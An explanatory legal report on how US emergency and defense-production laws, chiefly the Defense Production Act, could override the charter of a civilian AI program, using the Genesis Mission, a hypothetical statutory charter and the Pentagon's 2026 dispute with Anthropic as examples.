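# Emergency legal powers that could override a civilian AI program's charter in the United States

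## What a civilian AI program's charter is, and how emergency powers are switched on

A civilian AI program is a publicly created or funded effort to build advanced artificial intelligence, with founding rules that exclude or limit military work. Its charter is the document that sets the program's purpose and limits. A government that wants AI for medicine or open science might promise in the charter that the program will do no weapons work, will publish its findings and will keep its computers for civilian users.

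In the United States, such promises coexist with older laws that Congress wrote for wars and other crises. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block dealings that have a foreign element. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it. Whether any of these laws can override a charter depends on what kind of document the charter is, who holds the computers and trained models, and sometimes whether the president has declared a national emergency.

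### Forms of charter

The most durable form of charter is a statute, which a president cannot amend by order. Congress can change it only by passing another statute, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of each house to override a veto. But a later Congress can repeal the charter by the same ordinary vote that passed it.

A president can also set up a program by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. This is quick because Congress doesn't have to vote, but it also means any later president can revoke the order without Congress. For example, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, and on January 23 signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial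 Intelligence* (2025).

If the program is a private nonprofit corporation, its charter is its articles of incorporation, filed with a state. The directors can normally amend the articles by following state law and the bylaws. The state attorney general, who supervises charities, can go to court if the directors abandon the charitable purpose. No federal official can rewrite the articles, but the public has no vote on them. A board under financial pressure may also drop a clause that Congress would have kept.

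The weakest form of charter is a funding contract or grant. The two parties can amend it whenever they agree, and the government can often end it alone, because federal grant rules let an agency include a term allowing it to stop paying once the award no longer serves the agency's priorities. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, research teams usually keep their inventions under the Energy Department's current AI awards, and the government gets rights to use them. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which governs inventions made with federal money, the usual license goes to the federal government as a whole. If a civilian agency funds an invention on those terms, the Pentagon can use it without an emergency or any further step.

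### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a large US public AI program, on November 24, 2025. Its charter is Executive Order 14363, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order tells the secretary of energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal scientific datasets and AI models trained on those datasets. Researchers are to use the platform on at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials, fusion energy and semiconductors.

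Most of that is civilian science, but the order compares the effort with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and counts production plants and national security sites among the resources to bring in. It also requires security rules for the platform that fit its "national security and competitiveness mission." The Department of Energy (2025), which also makes the country's nuclear weapons, likewise included stronger national security among the aims when it announced the launch. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that two of the department's weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, would lead 13 Genesis projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

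As a charter, the order contains none of the promises described above. It does not ban weapons work. It lists publications among the results that the secretary reports to the president each year, but it does not require publication, and outside researchers must meet classification and export-control rules and pass vetting before they get access. The secretary revises the list of challenges annually to match the administration's research priorities, so the program could turn toward military problems without a new order. Under section 7(c), a standard closing clause, no one has a right to enforce the order in court, so a university that thought the Mission had strayed from science could not sue under it. By the definition used here, the Genesis Mission is a mixed program, not a civilian one.

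The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year cohort at 297 projects. By the first anniversary, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Congress had by then passed no appropriation for the Mission for fiscal 2027. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office in the department, and a Senate draft would have capped Genesis work at roughly $467.8 million. The Mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that the program could not reach its intended scale without "Congress making it their own." Money is the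 practical limit on a program that a president charters by executive order, because the president needs Congress to fund it.

### The White House order and accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the president signed an order on AI and a separate agreement with AI companies. Neither protects a civilian program, though both are easy to mistake for new AI law.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." According to a law firm briefing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), agencies must use the new term "to the maximum extent permitted by law" in correspondence, communications and "non-statutory documents," but existing regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. The order also calls for draft legislative language within 60 days, by November 28, to define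 super intelligence in federal law. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that an executive order cannot amend a statute, so the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 stands until Congress changes it. An order likewise could not rename AI in a program's statutory charter.

The agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The accord carries no penalties,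 and the US president called it "morally binding." All four commitments concern whether models behave safely, and none covers who may use them or for what.

The president followed up on October 4 by announcing a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and the director of the federal personnel office. None comes from the Energy Department or a civilian science agency. The Justice Department set up its own task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as the department's main point of contact with the Force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)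 reported that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire auditors and form their internal teams by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. These commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

### The example charter

Since no existing program makes all the promises at issue, an invented one has to serve as the test case. Suppose that Congress creates a federal research agency by statute, with these four clauses:

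1. The agency does no weapons work.
2. The agency publishes its results.
3. The agency reserves its compute and its models for civilian users. (Compute means the specialized chips and data centers on which AI models are trained and run.)
4. The president may remove the agency's director only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, and not over a disagreement about policy.

A private laboratory trains the agency's models under contract, so it holds copies of the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or retrain it for another purpose. The agency rents its compute from a cloud company. Foreign scientists also take part in the research, some working from abroad.

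In a variant, a private nonprofit, rather than an agency created by Congress, runs the program on a federal grant. Its articles of incorporation and the grant agreement both contain the first three clauses, and its own board hires and dismisses the director.

Clauses 1 and 3 form a statutory firewall, a provision in an act of Congress that forbids military use or control of a civilian program. The clauses bind the agency. The cloud company and the laboratory owe the agency whatever their contracts require, but the statute does not require them to refuse the Pentagon. A president who wanted the program's chips or models might not need to override the firewall if another law applied to the companies that hold them.

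### What a power can do to the program

Emergency and security laws can hurt the program in three ways. Some *redirect work*. A rated order is a contract marked under DPA rules so that the supplier must normally accept it and perform it before unrated work. Such an order might require the cloud company to serve a defense contractor first. The company would still own its machines and get paid, but the agency's training run would wait. Clause 3 would fail in practice even though no one had acted against the agency.

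Other powers *take property or people's output*. The government might take over a data center or demand a copy of the weights. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but that money goes to the owner and does not restore a civilian purpose. Unlike a factory, weights can also be copied while the original stays in place, so the agency can keep using its model but loses control over what others do with it.

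A power can also *impose silence*. A secrecy order on a patent application, or a decision to classify research, could leave the work in civilian hands but stop publication, which defeats only clause 2. Once results are classified, however, the foreign scientists usually cannot see them, and the agency may have to move the work to secure sites run by the defense or nuclear establishment. IEEPA fits this division less neatly. When the president blocks dealings with a foreign person, nobody takes the program's machines or orders it to work for the military, but the program loses a collaborator or supplier and its work changes as a result.

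All of these are powers over private parties. Federal agencies are different because the Constitution vests the executive power in the president, who ordinarily directs agencies by instruction and can dismiss most of their heads at will. The president can direct the Genesis Mission to work on a military problem without any emergency law, by instructing the secretary of energy and using money that Congress has made available for the purpose. In the example charter, the statute limits this power. An instruction to build weapons would contradict clause 1, and clause 4 gives the director some protection in refusing it. The strength of that protection depends on constitutional law about the president's control of the executive branch, and hardly at all on the emergency statutes.

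By contrast, a president has no general authority to give orders to the private laboratory or the cloud company and must find a statute that grants it. The same applies fully to the nonprofit variant. The president could not instruct the nonprofit or dismiss its director, so it is better protected than the agency from ordinary presidential orders. But because the nonprofit is a private party, every power over private companies can reach it directly, and the agency that funds it can threaten to end the grant payments.

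### The National Emergencies Act

Some of these statutes can be used only after the president declares a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring one and leaves the powers themselves to other laws, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. Congress passed the act after a special Senate committee found in 1973 that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the 1933 banking crisis, and that about 470 provisions of law gave presidents extraordinary powers.

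To use IEEPA to cut the agency's foreign scientists off from its work, the president would first have to declare an emergency. The act doesn't define an emergency or require a vote beforehand, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess a president's finding that one exists. Lawsuits have usually depended on whether the statute the president used allows the action taken.

The declaration does not activate any emergency powers by itself. The president must name each provision of law that the government will use, here IEEPA, either in the declaration or in an executive order, which can come years later. In October 2017, President Trump added a power to recall retired military officers to the emergency that President Bush had declared on September 14, 2001, after the terrorist attacks. A president can therefore use an old emergency to invoke new powers, but must still meet the conditions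 in each statute.

The president must immediately send Congress the declaration and any orders that name further statutes, and publish them in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. While the emergency lasts, the president must also report to Congress, for each six-month period, what the government spends because of it. From the published declaration and orders, a civilian program's staff would at least learn which law the government was relying on.

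An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation in the 90 days before. Renewal has become routine. For example, a notice of September 9, 2024, reproduced in the notes to U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, continued the 2001 emergency for another year. The oldest emergency still in effect dates from November 14, 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by a law and policy institute at New York University, dates its latest renewal to November 2025. An emergency can also remain in effect after the measures it was meant to support have ended. According to the same list, an order of January 1981 revoked a set of prohibitions on dealings with Iran but left the underlying emergency in effect.

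If it does not lapse first, an emergency ends when the president proclaims it over or Congress enacts a joint resolution to end it. Under *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*, termination does not affect pending proceedings, penalties already incurred, or rights and duties that have already matured. A laboratory that broke a blocking order in March could still face the penalty after the emergency ended in June.

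### How Congress lost its veto-proof way to end an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally allowed Congress to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass by simple majority and which does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision of immigration law, which the House of Representatives had used to cancel the attorney general's suspension of Jagdish Chadha's deportation. The Court held that any action by Congress that changes people's legal rights must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. The House resolution had done neither. A concurrent resolution to end an emergency passes both houses but does not go to the president, so under the Court's reasoning it was also invalid. In 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

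Before *Chadha*, a simple majority in each house could end an emergency. Now Congress needs two thirds of each house if the president wants to keep it. In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to use military construction money for a border wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Under the 1976 text, those votes would have ended the emergency. Instead, the president vetoed the resolution, and the House's attempt to override him got 248 votes to 181, when it needed 286. Both houses passed a second resolution that September, but he vetoed that too and Congress failed to override him. A joint resolution does work when the president is willing to sign it, as President Biden did in April 2023 to end the Covid-19 emergency.

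The act also does not reliably force Congress to review an emergency. It requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on termination. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* finds that in practice the two houses read this as permission to use fast-track procedures if a member introduces a resolution, not as a duty to vote. Those procedures are rules of each house, so a majority can set them aside. In March 2025 the House did so for the emergencies behind new tariffs by resolving that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day under the act's deadlines. In the case of the example charter, an emergency used against the agency could continue even if a majority in the Congress that created the agency still supported it and voted to end the emergency.

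### How many emergencies, and how many powers

The Preamble counted 48 emergencies in March 2026. Most rest on IEEPA and underpin sanctions on foreign governments and persons, so the number is a poor measure of how often presidents take control of domestic industry. The pace of new declarations has risen, though counts differ on how much. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, published in December 2025 and based on Brennan Center data, counted eight by President Trump in less than a year of his second term, compared with 11 in President Biden's four years and 12 in President Obama's eight. beSpacific's *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions*, which reposts a New York Times analysis, put Trump's figure at ten and the earlier average at about seven per four-year term.

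In December 2018, the Brennan Center published a catalog of 123 statutory powers that become available when a president declares an emergency, and later editions list more than 130. These powers range from freezing a company's foreign dealings under IEEPA to waiving rules on dumping garbage at sea. Few would be useful against an AI program. Several powers that would be useful, including rated orders under the DPA, secrecy orders on patents and the classification of research, don't require an emergency declaration.

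## Compelled contracts and allocation under the Defense Production Act

Rated orders come from the DPA, which Congress passed in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. The act began with seven titles, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) describes the three that remain. Title I lets the president put defense contracts first and allocate supplies. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions, a power to demand information from businesses, and the clause under which most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. One of the lapsed titles allowed the government to requisition property.

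Title I poses the greatest risk to the example charter because a president can use it in peacetime against both the agency's cloud company and its private laboratory.

### What section 101 authorizes

Section 101 of the act, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president three powers. The president may require a company to perform contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all its other contracts. To secure that priority, the president may also require a company to accept such a contract if the president finds it capable of doing the work. The president may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to whatever extent the president thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

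The first two powers exclude contracts of employment, so the government can't use a rated order to hire the laboratory's researchers. But it can order services from the laboratory and leave the laboratory to assign the staff.

### Which uses need a finding of scarcity

Section 101(b) requires the president to make two findings before using these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that there is no other way to meet defense needs without disrupting the normal civilian supply enough to cause appreciable hardship.

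Sources differ on when this condition applies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats the findings as a condition on every use of Title I. The statute's wording is narrower, and the Commerce Department, which runs the main system of rated orders, follows it. *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires the findings for controls on the general civilian market and applies only the department's own policy tests to narrower allocations.

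An order requiring one cloud company to serve the Pentagon first therefore needs no finding of scarcity, and neither does an allocation order addressed to that company alone. The president would need to make both findings to ration AI chips across the civilian market by deciding how many went to hospitals, banks and universities.

Rented computing time is a harder case because subsection (b) mentions only "material." Chips are a material, but renting them out is a service. When the department explained the condition in 2014, it added "[or service]", which suggests that it would make the findings for services too, though a court might not require it to.

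Subsection (c), which Congress added in 1975, sets separate rules for energy. To maximize domestic energy supplies, the president can order priority or allocation after finding that the goods or services are scarce, critical and essential to energy work, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without the order. This could affect an AI program indirectly, for instance if the government sent transformers meant for the program's data center to a power plant.

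### What counts as national defense, and who can receive an order

"National defense" in the DPA covers much more than the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) defines it to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign militaries and foreign critical infrastructure, and any directly related activity. It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection or restoration of domestic critical infrastructure. The government has used the act to speed deliveries of baby formula. An order that displaced the agency's work would therefore not have to be for a weapon. It could override clause 3, which reserves the compute for civilian users of the program, without affecting clause 1.

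The other definitions fit the AI industry fairly well. "Materials" include components and products, such as chips. "Facilities" include nearly all buildings except farms, houses of worship and private homes, so a data center qualifies. "Services" include any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development, production or use of an industrial resource, the construction of facilities, or "other national defense programs and activities." Renting out chips for a defense program easily qualifies. Model weights less clearly count as materials, because the definition covers technical information only when it is ancillary to the use of a material or product.

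Section 101 allows the president to compel "any person," which the 2014 rules define as an individual, a company, an association or other organized group, or a state or local government. The rules include the US government only "for purposes of administration of this part." This most naturally means that federal agencies count as persons when they place and manage rated orders, but not when someone wants to compel them to supply something. Courts also usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. The example agency is therefore an unlikely target for a rated order, although the rules do not expressly exempt it.

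This gives the agency little protection in practice, because the cloud company and the laboratory are both persons. In the nonprofit variant, the program itself is also a person.

### How a rated order works

President Obama delegated the Title I powers over most industrial goods and services to the secretary of commerce in 2012. The department's rules for using them are called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Before anyone can place a rated order, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must determine in writing that the program it supports deserves support for national defense reasons. Commerce has authorized five agencies to rate their own contracts: the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the rest of the government.

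Rated orders are either DO or DX. A DO order takes precedence over all unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both DO and unrated orders. A rated order must include its rating, a code for the program it supports, a signature, a statement that the order is certified for national defense use, and a specific delivery date rather than "as soon as possible".

FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* quotes section 700.13 of the regulations, which requires a person to accept every rated order and fill it regardless of other orders already accepted, unless an exception applies. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Emergency preparedness orders can shorten the limit to as little as 12 hours when a hazard is imminent and six hours after one has struck. The supplier also can't charge more than it does for comparable unrated work.

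The exceptions appear in the full text of the rules as of May 2025, which CustomsMobile, a trade reference site, reproduces. A supplier may refuse a rated order if:

- the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment;
- the supplier does not sell the item or perform the service;
- the supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
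- the buyer makes the item or performs the service itself, unless the buyer is the US government; or
- accepting the order would violate another Commerce Department order or regulation under the DPA or a related statute.

The list of exceptions does not include a promise to a civilian customer or the customer's charter. A cloud company whose standard terms forbid weapons work might rely on the first exception. Whether it could is close to the question behind the Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the DPA against Anthropic. But the list begins with the words "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the Commerce Department can take an exception away in a particular case.

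The supplier *must* also reject an order if it can't meet the delivery date, or if meeting that date would interfere with a rated order of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted. In both cases it must offer the earliest date it can manage. It can't reject a date because of a conflict with unrated work.

Ratings also pass down the supply chain. A cloud company that needs more networking equipment to fill a rated order must place rated orders for it, and its suppliers must do the same with their own suppliers. A program could therefore lose parts from a manufacturer that doesn't deal directly with the Pentagon.

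### A rated order for the program's chips

Suppose the cloud company has 100,000 AI chips. It has promised 60,000 of them to the agency for a 90-day training run and has 40,000 free. The Pentagon sends a DX order to rent 70,000 chips for the same 90 days.

The company has to change its schedule only if it can't otherwise deliver on time, so it uses the 40,000 free chips first. It is still 30,000 short. Because the agency's contract is unrated, the company must take those 30,000 from the agency, even if they are ready for delivery. The agency keeps 30,000 chips, half of what it was promised. Its training run, planned for 90 days on 60,000 chips, now takes 180 days if the work scales evenly.

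A DO order would have had the same effect, because the higher DX rating helps the Pentagon only against other rated orders. If the agency had first obtained a DO rating for its own contract, a later DO order from the Pentagon could not have displaced it, but a DX order still could have. To get any rating, the agency would need a cabinet secretary to determine that its work promotes the national defense. That could be awkward for a program founded to stay out of military work, even though the Act's definition of that term also covers civilian energy and infrastructure.

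The size and timing of the order also matter. An order for 40,000 chips wouldn't affect the agency's share. The company couldn't fill an order for 120,000 on time, so it would have to reject the delivery date and offer the earliest one it could meet. The Pentagon could then send a new order for 100,000 and take everything. But the rules bar a buyer from using a rating to get more than it needs, or sooner than it needs it. If the Pentagon's work could wait until day 91, the company would have grounds to object to the earlier date.

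The agency has fewer options. The provision that lets customers ask the government for help when a supplier reschedules a delivery covers only rated orders. The cloud company can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception if the rules cause it undue hardship, but it may have little reason to do so if the Pentagon pays the normal price.

Buying the chips outright would also require specific authority from Commerce or from one of the five agencies that can place ratings. The rules limit when a buyer can use ratings to obtain production equipment, which includes capital equipment used to furnish services. The Pentagon is one of the five agencies, so this requirement is unlikely to delay it for long.

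### Penalties, and lawsuits over displaced contracts

A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large cloud company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply.

Section 707 of the act protects a company from damages and penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later holds the order invalid. This protection can apply to claims by the company's other customers. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over airliners that arrived late during the Vietnam War, after the manufacturer had put military work first. A federal appeals court held that the protection could cover those delays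 even where officials had asked for priority informally, without a rated order.

In the chip example, the agency would lose 30,000 chips and probably its claim for breach of contract. It could still sue over losses that the order didn't cause. For example, if the company used the DX order as an excuse to divert 50,000 of the agency's chips and sold the extra 20,000 elsewhere, the Act's liability protection would not cover those 20,000.

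### Allocation orders

A rated order requires a buyer to place it, while an allocation order lets the Commerce Department control supply directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. A directive requires a company to take or stop an action, such as diverting supply from one product to another. An allotment sets the maximum quantity a particular program may use.

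Any of these could hurt the agency more than the DX order did. A set-aside could hold back 50,000 chips before the Pentagon had decided what to do with them. An allotment could limit the agency to 10,000 chips even if other chips sat idle. The company would have to accept and comply with any allocation order, subject to stated exceptions, under *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

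The department has limited its own use of its allocation power. It will allocate only when rated orders can't secure enough supply for national defense, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. Each order must have start and end dates and explain how it relates to existing orders. The rules also bar retail rationing. When the bureau wrote them in 2014, it had found no record of using its allocation power in decades. These limits are department policy, and a later administration could change most of them by issuing new rules.

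### From Korean War rationing to the pandemic

In the DPA's early years, the government routinely allocated materials. During the Korean War, its Controlled Materials Plan divided the national supply of steel, copper and aluminum among military and civilian users every quarter. Congress soon narrowed these powers. It added subsection (b) to section 101 in 1952, and in 1953 it ended most controls on the civilian market while keeping the powers for defense production. The requirement to find scarcity comes from these changes. Congress was trying to stop peacetime rationing of consumer goods, which helps explain why it left orders to individual defense suppliers alone.

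The government used its powers over the civilian market again during the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 18, 2020, President Trump found that health and medical resources, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the conditions in subsection (b). He gave the health secretary power to control their distribution, including in the civilian market. The next month, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep certain masks and gloves from leaving the country.

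The closest precedent for the chip example came that December, when the drug company Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its treatment for thyroid eye disease. Rated orders for Covid-19 vaccines had taken production slots that Horizon had booked at its contract manufacturer, Catalent. No one had objected to Tepezza or issued an order against Horizon, but patients had to wait for the drug because the government had given priority to vaccines made at the same factory.

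### Can the government make a firm produce something new?

The Tepezza case involved a factory that already made injectable drugs for other companies. It is less clear whether Title I can force a company to make a product it does not already make. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), a study of how the act applies to AI, James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, doubted that the government could do this.

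The wording of section 101 gives Baker some support. It allows the president to compel acceptance of a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority," which suggests that the company already takes similar orders and the government wants its own filled first. Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't sell. But section 101 also covers any person the president finds "capable" of performing the contract, and a firm can be capable of making something it has never sold. The agencies' broad definition of services, and Commerce's right to withdraw the exceptions, leave room for this broader reading.

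In March 2020, President Trump ordered the health secretary to use the DPA to make General Motors, a carmaker with no ventilator business, produce ventilators. GM was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a medical device company, and soon signed a contract worth about $489 million for 30,000 ventilators. No court had to decide whether the government could have forced an unwilling carmaker to do the same.

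For the example charter, Baker's doubt protects the laboratory more than it protects the compute, because a cloud company that rents chips to any customer already provides what the Pentagon wants. A laboratory that has only built medical models could argue that a weapons model is a different product, and the Pentagon would answer that the laboratory's business is training models. The laboratory's argument weakens as its commercial business widens.

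### Demands for information under Title VII

The president can also use the DPA to collect information from AI companies. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president require reports and inspect records where necessary or appropriate to administer the act, including for studies of the industrial base. In October 2023, President Biden relied on the DPA in Executive Order 14110 to have the Commerce Department collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the order's initial threshold, had to report their training plans, security measures, safety test results, and who held the model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and size.

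Supporters saw these reports as a way for the government to learn, before an emergency, what the industry could do. Critics objected that Congress had written section 705 for studies of defense suppliers, and that requiring continuing reports on AI safety amounted to regulation without a new law. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for quarterly reporting, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. No court ruled on whether section 705 could support the reporting requirement.

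The government could use a similar demand to learn which company holds the weights and how many chips are in each data center, which is the information it needs to write an effective rated order. The demand itself would not stop the example agency from publishing or make it do military work.

### Title III money

The government can also steer a company by paying it. Under Title III, it can offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and grants, and can buy products or promise to buy them. Companies can refuse the money, but if the private laboratory accepted a large purchase commitment for military models, it might move its best staff to that work while still technically fulfilling its contract with the agency. The charter would not prevent this, because it restricts the agency's work and not the laboratory's other business.

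Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

Title III normally requires the president to make a formal determination before the government buys or subsidizes anything. In April 2026, President Trump issued several determinations for energy projects, including one finding that natural gas pipelines, processing, storage and liquefied gas capacity were essential to the national defense. President Biden had earlier used Title III for clean energy technology, over the objections of some members of Congress. Congress included energy production in the definition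 of national defense, which weakens these cases as evidence of presidential overreach. They still show that one statute can easily support opposite policies. A president who wanted to fund data centers or power for AI could probably use the same definition.

A declared national emergency isn't required here either, but it loosens the conditions. In March 2020, President Trump waived several Title III requirements, including those for the presidential determination, for the duration of the Covid-19 emergency.

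### The expiration dates

Most of the DPA lapses on a set date unless Congress extends it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, usually for years at a time, but recent extensions have been short. The act expired on September 30, 2025. In November, Congress revived it through January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30, 2026.

The DPA's next expiration date is December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of the text for a stopgap spending law. Unless Congress extends the act again, most of Title I, Title III and Title VII would lapse after that date. The president signed that year's stopgap, H.R. 6500, on September 2. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that it funds the government through December 11 and extends a broad range of programs,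 but doesn't name the DPA, so the December date for the act rests on the Senate draft.

A lapse in the DPA would not protect the agency's chips, because Commerce's rules also rest on the Selective Service Act of 1948 and related statutes, which allow priority for military orders and do not expire with the DPA. President George H. W. Bush delegated the powers in those statutes to the department in January 1991, on the eve of the Gulf War, when the DPA had been lapsed since the previous October. Those powers support priority ratings but not the DPA's broader allocation power. Section 707's liability shield for companies does not expire, and a 1975 law preserves the energy powers in section 101(c). Congress can also revive the act retroactively, as it did in August 1991, when it backdated the renewal to October 20, 1990.

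### What H.R. 7688 would change

H.R. 7688, the main proposal for a longer renewal, would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a companion bill.

The best-known change in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) is a new emergency condition. The bill puts it inside section 101(b), next to the scarcity findings, so it would apply only when the president wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The Pentagon could still send the cloud company a rated order, such as the DX order for 70,000 chips, without an emergency. The Congressional Research Service instead describes the change as limiting Title I to declared national emergencies, presidentially declared natural disasters and public health emergencies,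 which would rule out such an order in ordinary times.

Even on the broader reading, the limit would be modest because a president can easily declare an emergency. The bill would, however, require the government to use the powers "to address" that emergency. A new time limit would cap controls on the general civilian market at one year, with one extension of up to 180 days after a report to Congress. That limit might matter more if the president rationed chips nationally.

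The bill would also require the president to consider a rated order "necessary" to promote the national defense, not just "necessary or appropriate." The president would still make that judgment, so a court might not review it much more strictly. The maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise to $100,000. Anyone challenging a DPA action in a civil suit would have to file in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The bill would also narrow the information-gathering power behind the 2023 AI reporting order by removing the president's discretion to demand whatever seems "appropriate."

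Under Title III, the bill would let the government hold stakes of less than 15 percent in companies it supports. It would raise the limit on what the DPA's fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. It would also remove the current requirement for an act of Congress before purchases and subsidies above $50 million. The last two changes would make it easier for the government to use money to steer companies.

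A less noticed clause could weaken the protections in Commerce's rules by letting agencies with Title I powers "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. That term comes from foreign investment law and covers many export-controlled items. If advanced AI chips or models qualified, an agency might set aside the supplier's right to refuse work it doesn't normally do. Because that right comes from the regulations, not the act, Baker's argument would then have to rest on the words of section 101 alone.

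## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its AI model, Claude, without the company's limits on military use. Anthropic is not a civilian AI program. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company held a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. But the company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed. The dispute is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a developer can keep its own rules under government pressure.

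### From the January memorandum to the federal ban

The Pentagon and Anthropic agree on most of the sequence of events described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In fall 2025 they began negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

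On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

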